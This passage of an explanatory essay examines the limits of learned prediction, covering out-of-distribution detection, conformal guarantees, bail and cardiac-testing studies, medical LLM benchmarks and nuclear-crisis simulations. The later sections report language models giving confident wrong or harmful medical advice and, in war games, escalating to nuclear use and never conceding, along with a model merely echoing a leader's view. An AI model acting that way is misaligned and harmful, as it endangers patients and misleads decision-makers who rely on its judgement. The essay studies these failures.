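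A simple program could catch that case, because 80 never appears in the records. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extending their 2022 conference paper) studies more generally when a model can learn to catch unfamiliar cases. The model trains only on familiar cases. In use, an unknown share α of the cases is unfamiliar, and the model has to flag those and classify the rest. The paper calls detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error its model can achieve, for every permitted mixture of cases.

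Detection of unfamiliar cases is not learnable if they can look like familiar ones and can make up any share of new cases. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 10% of familiar X-rays and on every X-ray of a disease that the model has never seen. If 1% of new patients have the disease, a model that flags every shadow correctly flags that 1% but wrongly flags 9.9% of patients, so it would make fewer errors by flagging nobody. If half of new patients have the disease, flagging every shadow is the better rule, because it correctly flags 50% of patients and wrongly flags only 5%. The training data is the same in both situations, so no algorithm can pick the right rule for both.

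Fang and colleagues turn this into a condition that must hold for every share α:

min R_α = (1 − α) × min R_in + α × min R_out

R_in is the error on familiar cases, R_out the error on unfamiliar ones and R_α the error on the mixture. A model that never flags anything makes no detection errors on familiar cases, and one that always flags makes none on unfamiliar cases. If the first model also classifies the familiar cases perfectly, the right-hand side of the condition is zero. But when α is one half, the best rule for the X-rays still gets 5% of patients wrong, so the condition fails.

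Even if no unfamiliar case looks exactly like a familiar one, detection is not learnable when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the model is an ordinary neural network of fixed size. Roughly speaking, an unfamiliar case could fall into any gap between the familiar ones, and such a network can't draw a boundary around every gap. Digital images are finite in number, but with one class of familiar images, the model would still have to be able to express almost every possible way of dividing all images into familiar and unfamiliar.

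The results are better when developers can limit the data the model will receive. If there are finitely many familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when each has one rule that is close to the best both for its familiar cases and for every kind of unfamiliar case that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues say this is achievable for images that differ clearly in both subject and style, as handwritten digits differ from photographs of animals. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the requirement that one amount of data be enough for all situations. Several of the negative results then become positive, but some remain negative, even where familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap.

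No detector of this kind would have flagged the asthma patients, because the records already contained patients like them.

### Guarantees for the average patient

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee that holds even if the model is bad. It gives a range instead of a single figure, and promises that the range will contain the true value with a chosen probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version, which works as follows for a drug that lowers blood pressure:

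1. Train any model on part of the data.
2. Use it to predict the results of 99 patients who were not in that part, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 4 points.
4. Add and subtract this number from each new prediction. If the model predicts a fall of 12 points, the range is 8 to 16.

The new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, for *n* held-back patients and a probability of 1 − α, the method uses the *k*th smallest error, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up. The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new patient could equally well have appeared anywhere in the data. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the ranges will be wide.

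The guarantee covers patients on average. If 5% of patients are under 25, a 95% range could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else. Patients would rather have a range that is 95% reliable for people exactly like them. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can promise this without assumptions about the data. When measurements vary continuously, no earlier patient is exactly like the new one, and the new patient's outcome might differ sharply from those of the most similar people. To allow for every possibility, the range must be infinitely wide on average. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes similar results that other researchers have proved for estimates of the average or median outcome of such patients.

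Barber and colleagues then tried to guarantee only that the range is 95% reliable within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however anyone defines the group. They proved that no method can do essentially better than crudely giving everyone a 99.5% range. That range misses 0.5% of patients, and even if they all belonged to one group making up 10% of patients, it would still be right for 95% of that group. If errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for everyone, a 99.5% range is about 43% wider than a 95% one, which might be tolerable. Extending the guarantee to groups as small as 0.1% of patients would make the ranges about twice as wide as the 95% ones, and the width keeps growing as the groups shrink.

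A method can guarantee much more if someone chooses the groups beforehand, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35. It can also give guarantees for groups of similar patients if there are enough patients for the number of measurements taken on each. If each patient has more measurements than about twice the number of patients, a general guarantee of this kind is no better than the crude solution. Statisticians can also assume that outcomes change smoothly, so that a patient of 41 is a good guide to one of 42. Ranges for individual patients then become reliable as the data grow. Making an assumption like this is also the reply to the no-free-lunch theorem. Smoothness is usually a reasonable assumption in medicine, but someone has to supply it.

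### When the new cases are different

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use the conformal method to decide when a language model should answer. They give each of *n* calibration questions an uncertainty score and set a threshold from the sorted scores. The model answers a new question only if that question's score is at or below the threshold. If the questions are exchangeable, the model will answer at least the chosen share 1 − α of them.

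This guarantees how often the model answers, but not that it is right. For that, the team use Bayes' rule:

P(right | answers) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

Here *c* is the number of calibration questions the model got right, and 1 − β is a lower bound on the probability that a right answer passes the threshold. Suppose the model gets half of 999 questions right and answers half of all questions. If at least 80% of its right answers pass, at least about 80% of the answers it gives should be right.

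The formula treats *c*/*n*, the model's accuracy on the sample, as its true accuracy, so the second guarantee is only approximate.

The method also depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues based their score on how strongly the parts of the network that are thought to store facts change its internal activity. On six datasets, a right answer from Gemma 3 4B received a better score than a wrong one with a probability of 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is true, the range was 0.50 to 0.70. With the new score, an average of 75% of the answers that passed the threshold were right.

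The team drew the calibration and test questions at random from the same datasets, so the questions were exchangeable by design. Real users' questions may not be exchangeable with the calibration questions. Suppose the answers a filter releases are right 90% of the time on common subjects and 40% of the time on obscure ones. If 10% of the released answers concern obscure subjects, 85% of all released answers are right. If that share rises to 60%, overall accuracy falls to 60%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. Moon's filter, calibrated on general trivia, had a similar problem with obscure subjects.

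A developer who knows the new mixture can correct for it by giving the obscure calibration questions more weight, but no reweighting can correct for a kind of question that the calibration data does not contain. A model can also cause the shift. If a hospital used the pneumonia model to send asthma patients home, the next asthma patients would no longer be exchangeable with the ones in the records, because they would be treated differently.

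### Small worlds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people can calculate the odds or estimate them from many similar cases, as a fire insurer does. Under uncertainty they have no such basis, as when someone starts a business unlike any before it. Conformal prediction can treat a prediction problem as one of risk only by assuming that the new case was drawn in the same way as the old ones.

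In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility from a set of rules for consistent choice, but he thought the theory applied only in a limited domain. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, and the result of each choice is known in either case. Savage called such a simplified situation a small world. He thought trying to plan a whole life this way would be ridiculous, since nobody can list everything that might happen.

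A trained model also works within a small world of the measurements in its records and the conditions under which people collected them. In *The Un-Modeled World*, an essay on machine learning in law, Fagan (2022) draws on the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's idea that learning needs a detectable pattern and a largely stable context. Go has both, but Fagan argues that if the champion Ke Jie could change the rules so that players captured pieces only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it had retrained. Fagan expects models to do well in settled areas of law but to need constant updating elsewhere, because people keep inventing things. The essay does not test this scheme, and new rules would also trouble human experts.

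The formal limits therefore matter least where conditions are stable and the data resemble future cases. The right assumptions about the world can overcome these limits, unlike the logical limits on what a reasoner can prove about itself. But the training data can't confirm all of those assumptions, so people have to look for evidence elsewhere.

The researchers on the pneumonia project knew several ways to stop a neural network from learning the asthma rule, such as leaving asthma out of the data, but they worried about similar rules they had not found. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They therefore used logistic regression instead, a simpler model that gives each measurement a visible weight. It performed considerably worse on one dataset, where the probability of ranking a patient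 who died as higher-risk than one who survived was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the network.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used a newer kind of readable model, which shows the effect of each measurement as a graph. On their dataset, it ranked patients slightly better than the less readable methods they tested. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. They suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more intensive care, and recommend investigating how hospitals treated them before anyone removes or edits those parts of the model.

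## How reliable are learned decisions in courts and hospitals?

The pneumonia records that made asthma look safe showed what happened to patients. Hospitals and courts also record decisions, such as which patients a doctor admitted or which defendants a judge released. A developer can train a model to predict either outcomes or decisions. A model that predicts decisions learns to imitate the decision-makers, including any mistakes that most of them share, whereas one that predicts outcomes can help expose those mistakes.

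### Imitating judges or predicting what defendants do

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released.

Suppose a court sees 100 defendants who face a minor charge but have often missed court dates, and 100 who face a serious charge but have a clean record. The judges pay too much attention to the charge, with these results:

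| | Minor charge, poor record | Serious charge, clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 90 | 50 |
| Released and then missed court | 36 | 5 |
| Jailed | 10 | 50 |

A model trained to imitate the judges learns to release 90% of the defendants with minor charges and 50% of those with serious ones. It will score well on any test that measures agreement with the judges while repeating their mistake.

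A model trained on outcomes learns that 40% of released defendants with minor charges missed court, compared with 10% of those with serious charges. If the court reversed its priorities and released 50 defendants with minor charges and 90 with serious ones, it would still release 140 people, but the model predicts that 29 (50 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.1) would miss court instead of 41.

This model contains no information about the judges' mistake, and it could make the same predictions without knowing what the judges decided. Someone can find the mistake only by first deciding that missed court dates are what matters, and then comparing the predictions with the judges' decisions.

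### Defendants with no recorded outcome

The figure of 29 depends on the assumption that the jailed defendants would have behaved like the released ones. Nobody knows whether they would, because people in jail have no chance to miss court. This is the problem of selective labels. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve.

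To release 90 defendants with serious charges, the court would have to free 40 of the 50 it jailed. If 10% of those 40 missed court, they would add four missed dates. But the judges may have had good reasons for jailing them that aren't in the files, such as a relative's warning that the defendant planned to leave the state. If 60% of the 40 would have missed court, they would add 24 missed dates, bringing the total to 49, compared with 41 under the judges' decisions. The court's records are the same in both cases, so no model can use them to distinguish the two cases.

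### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) dealt with this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Their data covered about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the team trained a model to predict missed court dates from the defendant's age, charges and criminal record.

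Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so over thousands of cases a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Suppose each hears 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The comparison then takes three steps:

1. Take the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. The records show what all of them did.
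2. Have the model pick the ten it considers riskiest and treat them as jailed, which leaves 80 free, as many as the strict judge released.
3. Count the missed court dates among those 80. If seven of the ten had missed court, 11 remain.

The strict judge's ten extra detentions prevented four missed court dates, while the model's ten would have prevented seven. This comparison doesn't require guessing whether anyone who was in jail would have missed court.

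The method can test only whether a model is better at choosing *additional* people to jail, not what would happen if a court released people whom even the lenient judge had jailed. The study's best-known figures come from a simulation that does release such people, so it has to estimate their behaviour from that of similar defendants whom judges released. In that simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or the share in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means a missed court date.

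### What if the judges had their reasons?

Judges see things that a file leaves out, such as a defendant's manner or whether any family came to court. The comparison between judges weakens this objection to the model, because the strict judge also saw the defendants and still did worse than the model at choosing whom to jail.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, using only the recorded facts. The imitator predicted better than the judges did, even though it lacked what they saw in court. On average, then, whatever judges added to the recorded facts made their predictions worse. Mullainathan, a member of the bail team, points out in a later co-written paper that even a single judge treats cases differently from day to day. Like the chess models, an imitator averages out such random errors but keeps shared ones. The model trained on outcomes did better than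 the imitator.

Judges may also have aims that the model leaves out. They might worry more about violence than about missed court dates, or want to avoid making racial disparities worse. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the release of a risky defendant could be a misjudged risk or a deliberate choice. Kleinberg and colleagues checked the aims they could measure and found that a court could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. A judge who cared about any mixture of these things would therefore have done better by following the model. They couldn't check aims that nobody recorded, such as keeping a single parent at home with young children.

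Comparing judges and models at the same release rate accounts for another difference in aims, which is how many people to jail. A judge who wants to jail fewer people will usually see more missed court dates, even if she predicts each defendant's behaviour perfectly. If the defendants she releases miss court more often than the same number chosen by the model, the difference comes from whom she chose to release.

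*Judging facts, judging norms*, a paper on how people label training data, notes that courts use predictions about reoffending when deciding on bail, sentencing and probation, and that developers often assume a model of the facts is the right support for these judgements. A 30% risk that someone will miss a court date doesn't determine whether they should be in jail. A developer could include judges' values by training the model on their decisions, but those decisions also contain the judges' mistakes.

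### Risk scores in actual use

A simulation assumes that the court follows the model. In practice, judges receive a score, which may not be very accurate, and decide for themselves.

US courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial risk score, for more than a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables but predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. This shows that training on outcomes doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it doesn't contradict the bail study, which tested a different model against judges.

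Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose methods D'Amour discusses, analysed a randomised trial in which a judge received a risk score in some cases but not others. The score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate. The score was a simple points system, so the trial is weak evidence of how well a more powerful model would do. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a court would get the gains found in the New York simulation.

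The New York model showed at most the third of the three abilities, and only in simulation. It did not reproduce the judges' errors, and a court that followed it would probably have avoided many of them. But the researchers, not the model, identified them as errors, using a standard based on New York law and their own choice of which outcomes to count.

### Which patients should doctors test for a heart attack?

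Doctors' decisions have the same problem of missing outcomes, but it is less severe. A defendant in jail can't miss court, whereas a patient sent home without a test can still have a heart attack, and the hospital may find out.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer studied emergency department decisions about patients who might have a blocked heart artery. A blockage needs quick treatment, but the tests that find it are expensive and some carry risks. The researchers trained a model to predict each patient's risk from the information available at the time, then looked for patients whom doctors had treated differently from what the prediction would suggest. Such a difference could mean that the doctor was wrong or that the doctor had information the model lacked, so the researchers checked what happened to the patients afterwards.

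They found that doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk who gained nothing from the test. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom went on to have heart attacks or die.

Suppose doctors test half of the patients with a 1% risk of a blockage and half of those with a 20% risk. Moving 100 tests from low-risk to high-risk patients would find about 19 more blockages at no extra cost. Financial incentives alone can't easily explain such a pattern. A hospital that earns money from tests has a reason to do too many, and one that is trying to save money has a reason to do too few, but neither has a reason to test low-risk patients while high-risk patients go untested.

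Doctors might still have had good reasons not to test some high-risk patients, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts. Patients don't choose which staff are on duty when they arrive, and testing rates differ between shifts. If the doctors who tested less had skipped only patients who didn't need a test, high-risk patients would have done equally well on every shift. Instead, they did better on shifts with more testing, while low-risk patients did not benefit.

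The study also suggests that doctors erred because they used too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to symptoms that are typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. This resembles the usual mistake in the Linda problem. A model trained to imitate these doctors would have learned to order tests for people who look like typical heart-attack patients.

Here too, the model predicted risk and the researchers identified the mistakes, using the patients' later health as the standard. This standard is harder to dispute than one based on a judge's aims, because doctors and patients broadly agree that they want to prevent heart attacks.

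### Do medical models notice questions with no answer?

In both studies, someone outside the model found the error. Language models also give medical answers directly to doctors and patients, who may have no outcome data to check those answers against, so it matters whether the models detect when they can't answer.

Maxime Griot and colleagues built a test called MetaMedQA and argued in 2025 that language models lack the metacognition that reliable medical reasoning requires. The test has 1,373 multiple-choice questions. The correct choice is a medical option in 1,096 of them, "None of the above" in 115, and "I don't know or cannot answer" in 162. The last group includes 100 questions about an organ that does not exist.

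*Jev in Medicine* (2026) gave the test to GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, and to Jev, the commercial model that failed the adapted Linda problem. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) gave it to GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The table shows how often each model picked these two options when they were correct. The GPT-4o figures are from Griot and colleagues, as *Jev in Medicine* reports them.

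| Model | Prompt | Picked "None of the above" when correct | Picked "I don't know" when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No warning | – | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | Warned that some questions might be unanswerable | – | 44.4–51.8% |
| Jev | No warning | 53.9% | 10.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | No warning | 73.9% | 4.3–8.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Also asked for its confidence and whether it needed more information | 19.1% | 25.9% |
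| GPT-5.5 | Also asked for its confidence and whether it needed more information | 67.8% | 56.2% |

GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the answerable questions correctly when it reasoned first, compared with 86.5% for Jev, but it was no better than Jev at recognising the unanswerable ones. Greater medical knowledge evidently does not give a model this ability.

The prompt seems to matter more. Warning GPT-4o to look for unanswerable questions raised the rate at which it identified them from under 4% to around half. Asking GPT-5.5 whether it needed more information may have served as a similar hint, which would explain why it did so much better than the newer GPT-6 Sol. The two teams' tests differ in other ways too, so this is only a likely explanation.

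Some of the failures are also less serious than they look. On the 100 questions about the fictional organ, Jev picked a medical option 52 times, "None of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" ten times. The test counts "None of the above" as wrong, but it is a reasonable answer to a question about an organ that doesn't exist. The 52 medical answers are harder to excuse. Jev picked "I don't know" far too rarely, though it was right 17 of the 18 times it did.

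GPT-5.5's stated confidence was more useful than its abstentions alone would suggest. It was right 84.9% of the time with an average confidence of 91.2%, whereas GPT-4.1-nano was right 56.4% of the time with an average confidence of 79.7%. A randomly chosen right answer from GPT-5.5 had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-5.5's wrong answers still had high confidence on average, so a doctor couldn't rely on low confidence to identify them.

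These models had some ability to represent a question as unanswerable, but mostly failed to correct for it unless a prompt warned them. The question writers supplied the standard, and whoever wrote the warning did part of the correcting.

### Diagnosing before the facts are in

Doctors often have too little information about a patient. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested five models in such situations and found that they often remained highly confident. The proprietary models were better calibrated and abstained more, but they still often made confident mistakes. Prompts that stressed uncertainty did not meaningfully help.

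That result doesn't necessarily contradict GPT-4o's improvement after a warning, because the two prompts gave different information. The warning indicated that "I don't know" might be the right option, while a prompt that describes a case as uncertain doesn't indicate how the model should respond.

Models can also abstain too much. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tests whether models wait for enough information before they diagnose a psychiatric patient. Even the most accurate models tended to diagnose too early, and their early diagnoses were less accurate than those they made with enough information. Prompting reduced this error but made the models hold back when they did have enough information. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more improved its diagnoses but did not fix its timing, and models with specialised medical training did no better.

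Small open models may fail to abstain even when their own probabilities show less certainty. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) used conformal prediction to turn each model's probabilities into a list of possible answers. When the researchers altered the questions, the average list for Llama 3.1 8B grew from about 3.7 options to about 4.4, and its accuracy fell to between 42% and 45%. Yet it abstained on fewer than 9% of the altered questions.

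A 2026 study of 21 AI models by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* also found that the models' reasoning remained limited at the initial diagnosis, when a doctor knows least. The researchers concluded that such models still need close human supervision, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*.

### Doctors and models together

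Supervision works only if doctors can tell good advice from bad. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Doctors who could use a language model alongside their usual resources had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

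So the doctors gained almost nothing from access to better answers. But the cases were written summaries, so someone had already done much of a doctor's job by selecting the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. It cites a later trial in which doctors received information about each case in stages and did modestly better with GPT-4's help.

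The opposite danger, that clinicians accept bad advice, has appeared in real clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined a language model built into the medical records of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 patient visits. The model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of them, but the panel found actively harmful advice in 115 visits, or 7.8%. In 67 of those 115, the harmful advice appeared in the clinician's final notes.

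The model also helped in 118 visits, where the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was completely gone from the final version. But clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, so much of the model's useful advice may have had no effect. Comparing the 118 removed risks with the 67 harmful recommendations doesn't show whether patients were better off overall, because one serious drug error could outweigh many small improvements.

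If the model had marked its harmful advice as doubtful, clinicians could have checked it more carefully, but the tests of medical self-knowledge suggest that such warnings would miss many errors. The Kenyan study also used the panel's reading of the records as its standard, rather than what later happened to the patients. The study therefore calls for trials that follow patients over time, which would provide the kind of outcome data that exposed the errors in heart-attack testing.

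## Can models advise in nuclear crises, where there are almost no outcomes to learn from?

Researchers found the errors in bail decisions and heart-attack testing by checking what happened to thousands of defendants and patients. Nobody can check advice about nuclear war this way. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, when no other country had any, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. A few later crises, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, came close to nuclear war, but much of what leaders said in private has never become public.

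The record also has an extreme form of the selective-labels problem. In 1962 President Kennedy blockaded Cuba instead of bombing the Soviet missiles there, and the crisis ended peacefully. We don't know whether bombing would have led to nuclear war, because no other president faced the same crisis and chose differently.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But a model could influence those decisions by summarising intelligence or drafting the options that a leader sees.

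### How little the record shows

About 81 years have passed without a nuclear exchange, in which two countries attack each other with nuclear weapons. Suppose that every year has the same probability *p* of an exchange and that the years are independent. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which 81 quiet years would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)⁸¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/81 ≈ 3.7%

A risk of 3.7% a year would mean an 85% chance of a nuclear exchange within the next 50 years. But the record also fits much smaller risks. The chance of 81 years without one is 44% if the annual risk is 1%, and 92% if it is 0.1%, so the record is only about twice as likely under the lower figure.

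An adviser in a crisis needs to know the risk per crisis, which is even less certain. If there have been ten serious crises, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 26% on the risk in each. The calculation doesn't show which actions raise or lower the risk.

The assumptions are also doubtful. An exchange was impossible before 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and leaving out those years raises the bound to 3.9%. October 1962 was clearly more dangerous than most months. If the risk varies, the calculation still bounds the average risk over past years, but not the risk next year. The years are also not independent, because leaders learn from crises. After the 1962 crisis, for example, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications line.

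McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that the risk may be rising, partly because nuclear weapons are spreading to leaders with few checks on their power and the memory of Hiroshima is fading. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, adds that people can study only crises that ended without nuclear use, so the restraint seen in them may not hold under greater pressure.

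### How people misjudge nuclear risks

Strategists have long assumed that rational leaders won't launch a nuclear attack if they understand that they would lose more than they gain. A language model that learns from strategists' writing may pick up this assumption, and models already tend to overestimate how rational people are when predicting their choices between gambles.

McDermott thinks the assumption has little basis, and describes overconfidence and three other biases that could affect leaders:

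- The planning fallacy is expecting a plan to go more smoothly than similar plans have gone.
- The illusion of validity is trusting a judgement because the evidence seems to fit together, even when it predicts little.
- The prominence effect is letting the goal that seems most important decide the matter, at the expense of the others.

Weather forecasters can correct overconfidence about rain because they make frequent predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Leaders in nuclear crises get almost no such practice. McDermott argues that the problem is worse for authoritarian leaders, who choose advisers for loyalty and rarely hear that they are wrong. However, McDermott applies general psychology to leaders, and most of the research reviewed in the article was not about people who controlled nuclear weapons.

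*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, another 2026 article in the Texas National Security Review, reports experiments in which 2,957 American adults read about an imaginary war with Iran that the United States would eventually win. They could continue the ground war or drop a nuclear bomb that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to use one as the expected number of American deaths rose.

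Respondents were also less willing to use a bomb to cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than from 8,000 to zero, although it would save 8,000 soldiers either way. Prospect theory predicts this, because each additional death seems to matter less than the one before. If the felt loss grew with the square root of the number of deaths, cutting deaths from 8,000 to zero would reduce it by 89, and cutting them from 20,000 to 12,000 would reduce it by only 32. Some respondents may have had a better reason, since a bomb that reduces deaths to zero also seems to end the war.

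### When people and machines share a bias

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop on how human and machine biases combine, held by the European Leadership Network, which works on security policy. Groups that included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers went through the same simulated crisis three times. In the first round they had ordinary intelligence updates and diplomatic options. The second round added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added automated warnings, which flagged points where bias might enter a decision but did not recommend what to do.

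Participants identified seven important biases. One was the illusion of control, such as the belief that leaders can raise and lower tension precisely. Another was the belief that one's own weapons are defensive while the other side's similar weapons are aggressive. Participants trusted the AI when it agreed with them and dismissed it when it didn't. But it sometimes exposed hidden assumptions or led them to consider more alternatives, so Pogrebna and Paul call it a "bias modulator".

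A leader who trusts a model only when it agrees with them can become more confident than the evidence justifies. Suppose a leader is 80% confident that an attack is coming, and judgements like this are right 80% of the time. A model with independent information is also right 80% of the time. The leader's confidence should rise to 94% if the model agrees and fall to 50% if it disagrees. A leader who ignores disagreement stays at 80% when the model disagrees. Over many such judgements, this leader's confidence will average about 90%, although only 80% of the judgements are right. If the model only repeats a view it picked up from the leader's question, its agreement is not evidence.

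The workshop can't show whether the automated warnings helped. Every group went through the rounds in the same order, so by the third round they had already practised twice. The findings also come mainly from participants' own reflections.

### Simulated crises

Simulations can provide many more crises than history does. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which a single model controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. On each turn, every nation chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attacks. The study ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

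All five models escalated at first, even in a neutral scenario with no initial conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 did not use nuclear weapons in any scenario. In the neutral scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 7% of actions by a version of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained. These models are now several generations old.

Payne tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, as the leader of one of two nuclear powers. The main rules were:

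- On each turn, both models assess the situation and their own abilities, predict the rival's next move, announce an intention and choose an action, which need not match the announcement. Neither sees the other's choice beforehand.
- There are 30 actions, which the game scores from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models see descriptions of the actions but not the scores.
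- The side with the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to the gap. A large enough lead wins the game.
- A nuclear-level action has a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that makes it one to three steps more severe.

The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic strikes or higher | All-out nuclear war |
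|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

According to Payne, 95% of games included tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target. That figure may be too high, because the count seems to include every action scored higher than tactical use, and two of those are threats to attack cities rather than strikes. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but in two games accidents turned its less severe nuclear actions into all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

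No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak score rose from 175 to 900.

Jensen and colleagues tested single decisions instead of whole games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied the wording and which country the model advised. Eight models answered each of the 9,514 resulting prompts five times. In the escalation scenarios, nuclear threats or nuclear use made up 8% of ERNIE's answers and 23% of GLM's, the lowest and highest shares among the models. Actual use was much rarer. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but also most often chose not to escalate at all.

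A game offers many more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does. Payne's games had about 31 choices each. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The number of choices could therefore explain only part of the difference between the two studies.

Answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. A model gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This is far more agreement than random choice would produce, but a leader who asked the same question twice could easily get different advice.

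### Why did the models escalate?

The rules of Payne's game explain much of the escalation. A side that conceded lost territory unless its rival conceded at least as much, which may be why no model ever conceded. A threat to destroy cities gained no more territory than a milder nuclear threat until one side had reached the level of tactical nuclear use. Civilian deaths did not count in the victory conditions, and a side that launched an all-out attack could still win if its rival had not done the same on that turn.

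The scenarios also encouraged escalation. Gemini chose all-out war after reading that whichever side struck first would probably survive and that waiting meant "certain destruction". Attacking was reasonable given that briefing, but a good adviser would have questioned the briefing.

The effect of deadlines may also come from the rules, because a rival can't retaliate after the last turn. Payne suggests instead that learning from human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that time pressure overcame this reluctance, though he acknowledges he can't prove it. The scenarios with deadlines also involved different threats, so the deadline may not have caused the change.

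Training data is another possible cause. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and say much less about how to de-escalate or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation earlier, but neither team tested it.

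Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when the prompt led them to reason in Japanese instead of English. Different associations in Japanese text could explain this. But text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in Rivera and colleagues' simulations the pretrained version of GPT-4 often used nuclear weapons and the fine-tuned version never did.

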